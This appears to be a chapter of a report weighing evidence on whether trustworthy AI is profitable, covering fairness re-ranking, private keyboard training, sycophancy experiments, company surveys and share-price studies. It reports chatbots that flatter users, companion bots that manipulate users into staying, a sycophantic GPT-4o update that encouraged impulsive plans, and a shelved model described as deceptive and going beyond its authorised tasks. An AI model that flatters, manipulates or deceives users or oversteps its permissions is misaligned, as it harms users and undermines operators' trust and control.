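LinkedIn sells recruiters a search tool that ranks candidates with a model trained to predict successful hires. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes an algorithm that re-ranks the results so that the split between men and women near the top matches the split among all candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. This is close to equal opportunity, because qualified men and women have the same chance of appearing near the top.

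The algorithm fills the list one place at a time. If a gender makes up a share $p$ of the qualified candidates, it should hold at least $pk$ rounded down and at most $pk$ rounded up of the first $k$ places. When a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes that gender's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate from any gender that is still below its maximum. If 40% of the qualified candidates are women but the model scores five men above every woman, the algorithm puts men in places 1, 2 and 4 and women in places 3 and 5.

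LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the re-ranked results.

| | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Places in the top 100 held by the under-represented gender, as a share of its target | About 77% | About 99% |
| Messages that recruiters sent | – | Within 1% of the original (p > 0.5) |
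| Messages that candidates answered positively | – | Within 1% of the original (p > 0.5) |

LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters. Geyik and colleagues write in their abstract that fairness improved "without affecting the business metrics", but their evidence doesn't rule out a small loss. They give no confidence intervals for the number of messages sent. If that number had fallen by 1% with a p-value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3.9% to a gain of 1.9%. With so many recruiters, the real interval may be much narrower, but the published figures don't show whether it is, and LinkedIn did not report a non-inferiority test. Messages are also only an early step towards a hire, and many employers take longer than three weeks to fill a job.

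A later LinkedIn test found that a fairness fix also benefited the business. Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, studied "People Also Viewed", a list of suggested profiles. Women on the list made more connections than men with the same score, so the model violated sufficiency and ranked women too low. The engineers first tried to fix this without using gender, but their best attempt reduced the gap only from 13.3% to 10.7%. They then recalibrated the scores separately for men and women, which closed the gap on past data and narrowed it in a live A/B test. The product's main measure, the number of actions users take on profiles, rose by a statistically significant 2%.

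The likely reason is that the old model's error had been costing LinkedIn clicks.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues also checked whether women would receive more unwanted contact once more people saw their profiles. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests under the new model and 20.3% under the old one. They reported 4.6 requests per 100,000 as unwanted under the new model and 4.7 under the old one. This is reassuring, but events this rare are hard to compare. If each group received a million requests, LinkedIn would expect about 47 reports per group, and reports would have to rise by roughly 40% to be distinguishable from chance.

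### Skin tones on Pinterest

Pinterest, a site where people search for and save pictures, has run a longer series of trials. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's attempts to show a wider range of skin tones in fashion and beauty pictures. Its diversity metric is the share of searches or recommendation lists whose top results include every range of skin tone.

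Pinterest's first method, round robin, takes a picture from each skin tone range in turn. A later method, a determinantal point process (DPP), chooses pictures that are relevant but differ from each other, so it can keep a very relevant picture that round robin would push down the list. Pinterest also changed the earlier step that gathers candidate pictures, since a ranking can't show skin tones that are missing from the candidates.

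| Part of the site | Change tested | Length and date | Diversity | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Round robin, compared with no diversification | 5 weeks, 2020 | +250% | Rose |
| Search | DPP, compared with round robin | 3 weeks, 2021 | Minor change | Rose |
| Search | More varied candidates, added to DPP | 4 weeks, 2022 | +14% | Rose |
| Related products | Round robin, compared with no diversification | 10 weeks, 2020 | +270% | Neutral |
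| Related products | DPP, compared with round robin | 4 weeks, 2022 | Small fall | Clicks and saves rose by over 5% |
| New users' home page | Round robin by topic and skin tone | 6 weeks, 2021 | +109% | Neutral |
| New users' home page | Round robin by skin tone alone | 4 weeks, 2021 | +650% | Neutral |

Each group had a few million users in the first two parts of the site and hundreds of thousands on the home page. Silva and colleagues conclude that some of these systems may not have been on the Pareto frontier, because increasing diversity did not reduce engagement and sometimes raised it.

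The gains are large partly because the starting points were low. The metric can't exceed 100%, so a 250% rise means that at most 29% of searches had shown every range before. For the home page, a 650% rise means that the figure had been at most 13%.

The second test on related products is the most useful for a business. DPP's results were slightly less diverse than round robin's, but it raised the share of users who bought something by 1.3%. Round robin had earlier left engagement unchanged, so it seemed to have no drawback. If Pinterest had stopped there, it would have missed those extra sales. So a neutral result doesn't show that a firm has found the best way to make its product fairer.

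For most of the other tests, the paper gives only the direction of the change in engagement. The metric also describes the people in the pictures, not the people looking at them. Pinterest does not try to infer its users' ethnicity, so these tests can't show whether the users it most wanted to include were the ones who responded.

### Private training for phone keyboards

Phone keyboards suggest words using small language models, which developers train on what people type. Google trains the models for its keyboard, Gboard, with federated learning. In the original version, each phone calculates how the model should change to fit its owner's typing and sends only that change to Google, which combines the changes from thousands of phones. To add differential privacy, Google limits the size of each phone's contribution and adds noise. The privacy guarantee covers everything one phone contributes.

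Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, report live tests of more than twenty private models. In five European languages, the share of words predicted correctly rose by 8% to 12%, but the private neural networks were replacing a much simpler type of model, so this says little about the cost of privacy. These three replaced neural networks trained without differential privacy:

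| Language | Change in correct predictions | Change in suggestions that users picked |
|---|---|---|
| US English | +0.11% | −0.39% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | +0.29% | +0.18% |
| Indian English | +0.40% | +0.19% |

The private models did about as well as the ones they replaced. Google had first trained them on public web pages, which reduces the private training they need, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the noise. Google was satisfied enough to require differential privacy for all future neural language models in the keyboard.

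The privacy guarantees were fairly weak, though. Epsilon ranged from 5.1 to 9.6 across the seven models with a published value. At an epsilon of 9, one phone's data could multiply the probability of a result by about 8,000.

Google later strengthened the guarantee. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, tested a new English model on 3.5 million devices per group. Converted to the measure used above, the new model's epsilon was about 4.1, compared with 7.5 for the model already in use, so the largest possible factor fell from about 1,800 to about 60. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not noticeably change. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

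Google achieved this by changing how often each phone takes part. Under the old system, a phone could join whenever it was charging and on Wi-Fi, and might contribute to as many as 8 of 5,000 training rounds. Under the new system, phones upload encrypted data before training starts, and a program on Google's servers spreads the contributions evenly so that no phone contributes more than three times. This moved the Pareto frontier because each person has less influence on the model, so Google can give the same guarantee with about half as much noise.

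The new system may be weaker in a way that epsilon doesn't measure. Typing data now leaves the phone, and users depend on special hardware to keep Google from reading it. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of such hardware have known security limitations. In return, outsiders can inspect the programs allowed to process the data, which was impossible before.

Average typing speed could also hide losses for people with unusual vocabularies. In the laboratory, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training harmed rare groups most.

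A better score in the laboratory doesn't always carry over to a live product. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that a privately trained model for SwiftKey, Microsoft's keyboard, clearly outperformed the existing model on stored data but made only a small difference to how often users corrected their text during a two-week live test. SwiftKey also learns each user's habits, and after a while this personal model outweighs the shared one. The improvement was visible mainly among newer users.

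### Fairness in assigning work

Fairness can affect a business through its workers as well as its customers. In 2019 researchers ran a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers use lists to collect products from shelves. Half of the 50 workers scanned a bar code to get their lists, which appeared to come from an algorithm. The others got theirs from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm, according to the Olin Blog (2021) of Washington University's business school.

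In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) report that workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their lists rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and worked 16% to 18% more efficiently. A second experiment with different workers had similar results. The gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*.

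This is evidence that feeling fairly treated can make people work faster, but the trial didn't test whether a fairer algorithm does. Both groups received work under the same rule, so any metric of the rule's fairness would have been the same for both. The sample was small, since the 4,486 recorded lists came from only 50 people. Being handed a list by a person may also affect workers in ways unrelated to fairness.

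*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in Peru in which productivity fell when an algorithm assigned cases to staff. The researchers worked with the national environmental enforcement agency, whose legal analysts handle cases against companies under strict deadlines. Managers had often divided the cases unevenly. In the second half of 2023, the agency randomly chose some analysts to receive cases from an algorithm that evened out workloads, while managers continued to choose cases for the rest. The trial covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

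Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned the work. The share was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm did, a loss of about one timely case in eight. Fines and appeals did not change, so the analysts were not giving up speed to improve quality. Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the fall to the algorithm's lack of information about staff, which managers had used to give complex cases to experienced analysts.

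The algorithm equalised workloads but also took the assignment decision away from managers, so the 5-point loss cannot be attributed to equal workloads alone. The loss might have been smaller if managers had been allowed to swap cases. The agency also tried a milder form of automation, showing suggested completion dates on randomly chosen cases. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned.

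### Chatbots that flatter

In the trials at LinkedIn, Pinterest and Google, the business measures mostly held steady or improved as the trust metric rose. Experiments with chatbots have found cases where users prefer the less trustworthy version. Most of these cases involve sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some used a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the others used one that was less likely to take their side. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right about the conflict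 and were 10% less willing to repair it.

A firm that measured trust by asking users would therefore have chosen the flattering version. Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives developers little reason to reduce flattery. But people's stated intention to return is weaker evidence than a record of whether they returned.

In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them. Of these participants, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half of participants preferred one of the other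 two chatbots, so a company could still find customers for a less flattering product.

There is also evidence that users can find a chatbot too flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments, donations and public policy. Some first consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's initial view, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic one. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again when their answer could determine whether they got it, although this last result is statistically weak (p < 0.10).

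These results are consistent if users like some flattery but current chatbots already provide about as much as they want. Cheng and colleagues compared the normal amount of flattery with less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more. The subject may matter too, since people are probably keener to hear that they were right in a quarrel than that they have chosen the right investment. If this explanation is correct, a company has no commercial reason to make its chatbot more flattering than its rivals' chatbots, but it may lose users by making it less flattering.

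Flattery also did less harm in the second experiment than most researchers expected. Of 249 experts, 82% predicted that AI advice would push people with opposite views further apart. Instead, the ordinary chatbot brought their decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers to factual problems more accurate. Extra flattery weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore be better than no advice, even if a less sycophantic one would be better.

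### Chatbots that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and may earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies to users' goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. It identified six manipulative tactics, such as suggesting that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

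In controlled experiments, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because they made people curious or angry. People did not enjoy the conversations more. The replies also made participants feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A firm that judged the replies by minutes of use would keep them, even though they might leave it with fewer subscribers a year later.

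Records of real conversations support the same conclusion but can't establish the cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who would have talked for longer anyway may be more likely to express romantic interest. Only an experiment could separate these explanations, but a researcher would struggle to justify encouraging vulnerable users to form romantic attachments to a chatbot.

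### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it, and it scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Some expert testers felt that something about its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because it trusted the favourable results.

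The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release, following public complaints. The company later said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new training signal had probably weakened the one that had limited sycophancy.

The A/B test may have correctly shown that users liked the model, but it could not measure the damage to OpenAI's reputation. The bad publicity came only after the full release. Even if it had come during the test, people in both groups would have read the same news, and A/B tests measure only differences between groups.

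### Effects that a live test can miss

Users who share a market can also affect one another. When half of LinkedIn's recruiters get a new ranking that shows them more women, they may write to women whom the other half also want to hire. If those women then answer fewer messages from the second group, the new ranking will look better in the test than it would if every recruiter used it. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that such interference could have affected their figures on connection requests.

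Most of the company trials lasted between three and ten weeks, which is too short to show losses that build up slowly. Suppose a change makes each user 2% more active but causes an extra 0.5% of users to leave every month. After one month, total activity would be up by 1.5%. After four months the gain would be gone, and after a year activity would be 4% lower than without the change.

An unchanged average can also hide gains for some users and losses for others. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, looked for this in thousands of LinkedIn's A/B tests. They used the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the numbers of visits that $n$ users make, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $\epsilon$ is a number that expresses how much the firm dislikes inequality (it has nothing to do with the epsilon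 of differential privacy), the index is

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar{x}}\left(\frac{x_1^{1-\epsilon}+\dots+x_n^{1-\epsilon}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}$$

Suppose two users each visit five times a week, and after a change one visits nine times and the other once. The average is still five. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, the index rises from 0 to 0.2, so the firm would give up 20% of all visits to have the rest shared equally. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that changes with no effect on the average often affected inequality, usually unintentionally. LinkedIn cancelled one feature for this reason.

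They also found changes that helped both the business and the users who had been getting least from the site. One notified job seekers of new vacancies within minutes. It increased use of the site, especially among people with weaker professional networks, who were less likely to hear about jobs from friends.

Most of these trials changed one trust metric and measured few others. The results reported for the recruiter test cover gender but not age or ethnicity, and a ranking that is fair to women overall could still be unfair to older women. The results reported for the keyboard tests do not show whether private training made predictions worse for particular groups of users.

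Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish. Employees of LinkedIn, Pinterest and Google wrote the reports on their own products, and a company has little reason to publicise a test in which fairness reduced sales. The published trials are therefore likely to be more favourable than the unpublished ones. LinkedIn also multiplied its published results for the job notification by a random number to protect confidential information, so readers can tell that use of the site rose but not by how much.

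## Company surveys, share prices and reported cases

Live tests compare versions of one product over a few weeks. People who claim that trustworthy AI benefits a whole company financially usually rely on surveys of managers, movements in share prices, and well-known successes or failures. Nobody assigned these companies at random to have better or worse AI, so those with trustworthy AI may differ from the rest in other ways that affect profit.

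### Fifteen times the returns

In September 2026 the software company SAS published the second edition of its *Data and AI Impact Report*, with research by the market-research firm IDC. In its German press release, SAS (2026) states that AI projects become 15 times as likely to be profitable if a company adopts measures that make AI trustworthy. SAS sells software for managing data and AI, including governance tools, so it benefits if customers believe this.

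IDC surveyed 2,699 decision-makers in 28 countries, focusing on banking, insurance, life sciences and the public sector, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Trustworthy AI practices drive high ROI and business success*. Each organisation received a score out of 100 for its data quality, its oversight of models, explainability and fairness, its responsible AI policy, and its auditing. IDC called organisations with at least 80 points leaders and those with fewer than 40 laggards. 62% of leaders reported strong or high returns on AI, compared with 4% of laggards.

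This finding is narrower than the claim in the press release. It concerns what managers said about their organisations, not how many projects made a profit. It also compares organisations with each other, so it doesn't show that any organisation's returns rose after it adopted the practices.

The comparison leaves out every organisation that scored between 40 and 79. Gibson (2026), in *Trustworthy practices boost companies’ ROI in AI*, describes the firms with the strongest practices as "a comparatively small market segment". Suppose that 10 of every 100 firms are leaders, 60 are in the middle and 30 are laggards, and that 30% of the middle group report strong returns. Leaders would then report strong returns 15.5 times as often as laggards, but only 2.9 times as often as all other firms together.

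The headline figure was much smaller in the first edition, a year earlier. Respondents classed as leaders were 1.6 times as likely as those classed as followers to report double or greater returns, according to BizTechReports' *Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards* (2025). Much of the almost tenfold increase in the headline figure could come from comparing more extreme groups and asking about a different outcome. Gibson also reports a more modest figure from the 2026 edition, in which leaders' gains across 13 outcomes, including revenue growth and cost savings, were 1.85 times as large.

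The five criteria describe an organisation's practices rather than its models. A lender could have a fairness policy and an audit committee but still run a model with a large gap in error rates. Data quality is a further complication, because good data can make a model more accurate and profitable without making it fairer or more private. SAS itself reports that organisations with an optimised data infrastructure are four times as likely to earn strong returns.

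Results for whole countries show a looser link. SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025) gives average scores out of 5 for trustworthiness and self-reported impact in 23 countries and regions, of which these are six:

| | Trustworthiness | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 3.76 | 3.30 |
| Canada | 3.52 | 3.01 |
| Ireland | 3.26 | 4.06 |
| South Africa | 2.72 | 3.24 |
| Nordic countries | 2.72 | 2.64 |
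| United Arab Emirates | 2.28 | 2.60 |

Across all 23, the correlation is about 0.5, so differences in trustworthiness account for roughly a quarter of the variation in impact. Part of this correlation may arise because managers who rate their governance generously in surveys also rate their results generously.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Geekzone's *AI market continues to mature in APAC, SAS report shows* (2026) reports that in Oceania, trustworthiness rose by 3.3 points between the two editions while impact fell by 13. The article partly attributes the fall to early optimism in the 2025 answers. If so, the impact score reflects managers' optimism as well as their returns.

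### A high ratio with no effect

The 2025 edition reports that organisations with more mature AI invest more in responsible AI. Experience could therefore explain both the practices and the returns, as could good management or a large budget.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Of 1,000 firms, 200 are well run. Among these, 90% adopt trustworthy AI practices and 60% report high returns. Among the other 800, 10% adopt the practices and 5% report high returns. Within each group, adopters and non-adopters are equally likely to report high returns.

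| | Adopters | Adopters with high returns | Non-adopters | Non-adopters with high returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms | 180 | 108 | 20 | 12 |
| Other firms | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| All firms | 260 | 112 (43%) | 740 | 48 (6.5%) |

Adopters report high returns 6.6 times as often as non-adopters, even though adoption does not affect returns. The ratio is larger if a survey compares only leaders with laggards. If all the leaders were well run and none of the laggards were, leaders would report high returns 12 times as often, which is close to SAS's figure.

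The practices might still be profitable. Suppose they made high returns a fifth more likely in both kinds of firm, raising the share of firms with high returns from 60% to 72% in one kind and from 5% to 6% in the other. The ratio between adopters and non-adopters would then be 8.0 instead of 6.6, but a reader who saw only the 8.0 could not tell how much of it came from the practices.

Causation could also run the other way, because a company whose AI projects have made money has more to spend on governance. SAS reports that 85% of leaders plan to increase their spending on trustworthy AI by at least 10%, compared with 26% of the organisations that are falling behind. It concludes that the leaders are extending their advantage, but earlier profits could also explain the difference in spending plans.

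### Surveys by other firms

A survey by the IT services company NTT DATA is more obviously circular. Its *2026 Global AI Report* (2025) sorts 2,567 respondents into 397 leaders, 516 laggards and 1,654 in neither group. Leaders were 3.6 times as likely as other organisations to have profit margins of 15% or more. However, NTT DATA describes its leaders as companies already earning strong returns on AI. If it chose them partly on those returns, their high profits are unsurprising. The survey is also more about general skill with AI than about trustworthiness.

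The consultancy EY reported smaller differences in its *Responsible AI Pulse* survey of 975 senior executives, published in October 2025. Companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. These ratios of 1.34 and 1.65 are more believable than 15.5, but good management could also explain them. Like SAS, EY has a commercial interest in such findings, because it advises companies on responsible AI.

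McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* uses responses from more than 750 leaders in 38 countries to describe companies' progress on responsible AI. It argues that companies can realise AI's benefits only by deploying it safely and responsibly. Testing that argument requires data on what happened to companies' profits, which a count of those following responsible AI practices doesn't provide.

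Many managers seem unconvinced, or at least slow to act on AI risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* cites a McKinsey survey in which 64% of respondents named inaccuracy as a risk, 63% regulatory compliance and 60% cybersecurity. Not all of those who named a risk were taking steps to reduce it.

All these surveys share the weakness that few companies know what their AI earns. The consultancy Cynozure found that only 15% of organisations put a monetary value on the impact of their data and AI, and 30% did not measure that value consistently, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI adoption surges, but only 15% of organisations can prove financial impact*. If SAS's respondents are similar, most of those who reported strong returns were giving an impression rather than a figure from their accounts.

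### Share prices after AI failures

Share prices don't depend on what managers say in a survey. An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value by comparing the share's return with the return that investors would normally have expected that day. For a share with return $R_t$ on day $t$, when the market returns $R_{m,t}$, the abnormal return is

$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

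The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share moved with the market before the news. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1.2, the share should fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. If the share falls by 4.2% instead, the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of 300 million dollars for a company worth 10 billion. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted slowly.

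*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and the losses were greater for small companies and for more recent failures. Accuracy failures caused the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

A company that cared only about its share price would therefore worry least about fairness. But investors react to what a failure will cost the company, which can be much less than the harm to other people. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' financial filings. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that disclosure catches up only where someone can hold the company to account. Unfair treatment may move share prices little because its victims often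 don't know about it or can't easily sue.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports far larger losses at five American banks and financial firms, with an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. The whole industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five firms, a single large fall can distort the average, since one fall of 85% and four of 5% would produce about the same figure. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than firms without them. The incidents may have caused these problems, or firms already in trouble may have been more likely to have incidents.

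In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, a loss of about 35 million euros for a company worth 20 billion. A small fall in share price after an AI failure may therefore partly reflect investors' doubts about AI spending in general.

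Choosing the wrong benchmark can distort the result further. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) considers bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD. If Intel falls by 5% and AMD's gain lifts an index of chipmakers by 1%, Intel appears to have lost 6% when measured against that index. The same could happen when one AI company's failure sends customers to another.

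Companies may gain by being open about their risks. Wang and Yen's *Does AI bring value to firms?* examined American companies' annual filings and found that investors seem to value the disclosure of AI risks. This is only a correlation, and companies that use AI more probably have both more to gain from it and more risks to disclose.

### Investors and the release of ChatGPT

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how investors price failures that haven't happened yet. They argue that the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made investors more aware of AI's risks as well as its promise. They compared American companies by their ESG ratings, which score how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. They left out technology companies to study firms that use AI rather than develop it.

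Over about two weeks, shares in the lowest-rated fifth of companies had an abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with +1.0% for the highest-rated fifth. The link between ratings and returns was stronger for companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between high-rated and low-rated companies. But options that pay out if a share price collapses became relatively more expensive for companies with poor ratings, which suggests that investors feared rare disasters.

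Their economic model assumes that the chance of a disaster is

$$p = p_0 + \eta z(1-s)^2$$

where $z$ is the extent of a company's AI use, $s$ is the quality of its risk management (both from 0 to 1), $p_0$ is the chance without AI and $\eta$ sets how dangerous AI is in badly managed companies. If $p_0$ is 1%, $\eta$ is 8% and the company uses AI fully, the chance is 9% with no risk management, 3% with management of quality 0.5 and 1% with perfect management. The first half of the improvement removes three times as much risk as the second. The share-price data fit this pattern, because the lowest-rated fifth did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, while differences among the better-rated companies were small.

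Fear of disasters can lower a share price even if expected profits stay the same. If a company is expected to earn 10 a year and investors require a return of 8%, it is worth 125. If they start to require 8.25% because of the added risk, it is worth 121, a fall of 3%. The company then has to offer investors a higher return whenever it raises money, so poor risk management costs it money even if no disaster happens.

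On this account, anyone who buys the riskier shares after the fall should earn slightly more from then on. Ceccarelli and Wang found that, among companies heavily exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought low-rated shares and bet against high-rated ones returned about 55% in 2023 and 2024. They interpret this as compensation for risk. But a price fall of a few percent implies extra returns of only a few percent in total, so most of the 55% probably had another cause, such as luck or unexpectedly high profits at the low-rated companies. An investor who avoided those companies because of their ratings would have missed the gain.

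The timing of the first test is another problem, because on the day ChatGPT came out, the chair of the US central bank signalled slower interest-rate rises and the stock market jumped. Ceccarelli and Wang found a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, which makes a coincidence less likely. Their results still concern ratings of whole companies, which are weak evidence about the fairness or privacy of any particular model.

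### What customers would pay

A company could also profit from trustworthy AI by charging more for it. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) tested whether people would pay more in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, a study of more than 1,000 people in Germany. Participants chose repeatedly between imaginary AI assistants that differed in price and other features. For example, if people choose a plain assistant at 5 euros a month as often as an explainable one at 6, the explanations are worth about 1 euro a month to them.

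The participants valued explanations, but a small extra cost cancelled out that preference. They cared little about energy efficiency. None of them had to pay for the assistants, and people may overstate in a survey what they would actually pay.

An older experiment with real money, though not with AI, suggests that how much people value privacy depends on whether they already have it. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, gave shoppers either an untraceable 10-dollar gift card or a 12-dollar card that would record their purchases under their names, then offered to swap it for the other. About half the people with the anonymous card kept it, giving up 2 dollars for privacy. Only about a tenth of those with the traceable card gave up 2 dollars to get the anonymous one.

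If customers treat AI in the same way, few will pay extra for a private version of a product, but many may object if a company removes privacy they already have. A company that tested only a paid privacy option would then underestimate what it could lose by weakening its standard protections.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A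 later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

There is good evidence that a poor result on trust metrics delayed a product, but the cost of the delay has to be inferred. OpenAI lost money only if customers would have paid more for GPT-6.1, or if they left for a competitor while they waited.

The benefit is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows what the model would have done after release. OpenAI might have had to withdraw it, as it did with the sycophantic update of 2025. A model that goes beyond its authorised tasks is also a faulty product, since a business that asks for a summary of its files does not want them deleted. Some of the behaviour that failed the alignment tests could therefore have driven customers away, so holding the model back might have been profitable even for a company with no interest in safety.

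### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Investors once valued Character.AI, which ran companion chatbots, at more than 1 billion dollars. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over 32 million dollars, subject to court approval.

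The lawsuits, the bankruptcy and the bid are documented. The claim that unsafe chatbots caused the bankruptcy is a plausible inference, because lawsuits bring legal bills and bad publicity and can deter investors. But the company had other difficulties. Google hired its founders in 2024, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which may have made the service safer but also driven away some of its keenest users. Chatbots are also expensive to run, and larger companies offer competing products.

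Comparing the company with similar ones would help separate these causes. If companion apps that faced no lawsuits failed at the same rate, the lawsuits would look less important. The fall from $1 billion to $32 million is a poor measure of what the safety failures cost, because the first figure was investors' estimate of the company's future and the second is the price of its platform in a forced sale.

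Privacy affected the sale as well. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale of users' chats (TechSpot, 2026, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). Character.AI says user data will move to the buyer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Excluding these may have lowered the price, but working out by how much would require knowing what the buyer would have bid for everything.

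## Why the business question needs more study, and how to study it

A company that wants to know how trustworthy AI would affect its profit has to combine studies that each leave something out. Laboratory experiments often score models on several trust metrics but measure accuracy instead of profit. Studies that estimate profit mostly cover only fairness. Live tests could measure both profit and several trust metrics, but companies publish few of them. Company surveys can't separate the effect of trustworthy AI from that of good management.

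### What researchers measure

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, reviewed methods for reducing bias and counted what researchers in the field measure. The methods are for models that retrain on people's reactions to the models' earlier output. For example, a music app that rarely plays new artists collects little evidence that anyone likes them, so its next model may play them even less.

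Of the 347 papers they screened, 24 tested a method in a simulation or a live A/B test that included this feedback. Of these, 54% reported only how well the system performed, 17% only fairness, and 29% both (seven studies, although the abstract gives six). Performance usually meant clicks or ranking accuracy, so even the studies that reported both provide little evidence about profit. The sample is also narrow, since 22 of the 24 concern recommender systems.

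Lack of access to company data doesn't fully explain the gap, since 17 of the 24 studies had at least one author who worked in industry. Yet industry papers and live tests were the most likely to report performance. Companies may not know which groups their users belong to, and a company that publishes a fairness gap gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

McCormack and Bendechache found a similar pattern across trustworthy AI as a whole, where most papers evaluate one principle at a time. Many researchers also didn't explain why they chose their metric or whether they considered others, so it is risky to combine one paper's result on fairness with another's on privacy.

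### Principles without metrics

A trial can include a principle only if researchers can score each version of a model on it. McCormack and Bendechache found many metrics for fairness and robustness and a few for privacy and transparency. They found none for the other three EU principles, which are human agency and oversight, accountability, and societal and environmental well-being.

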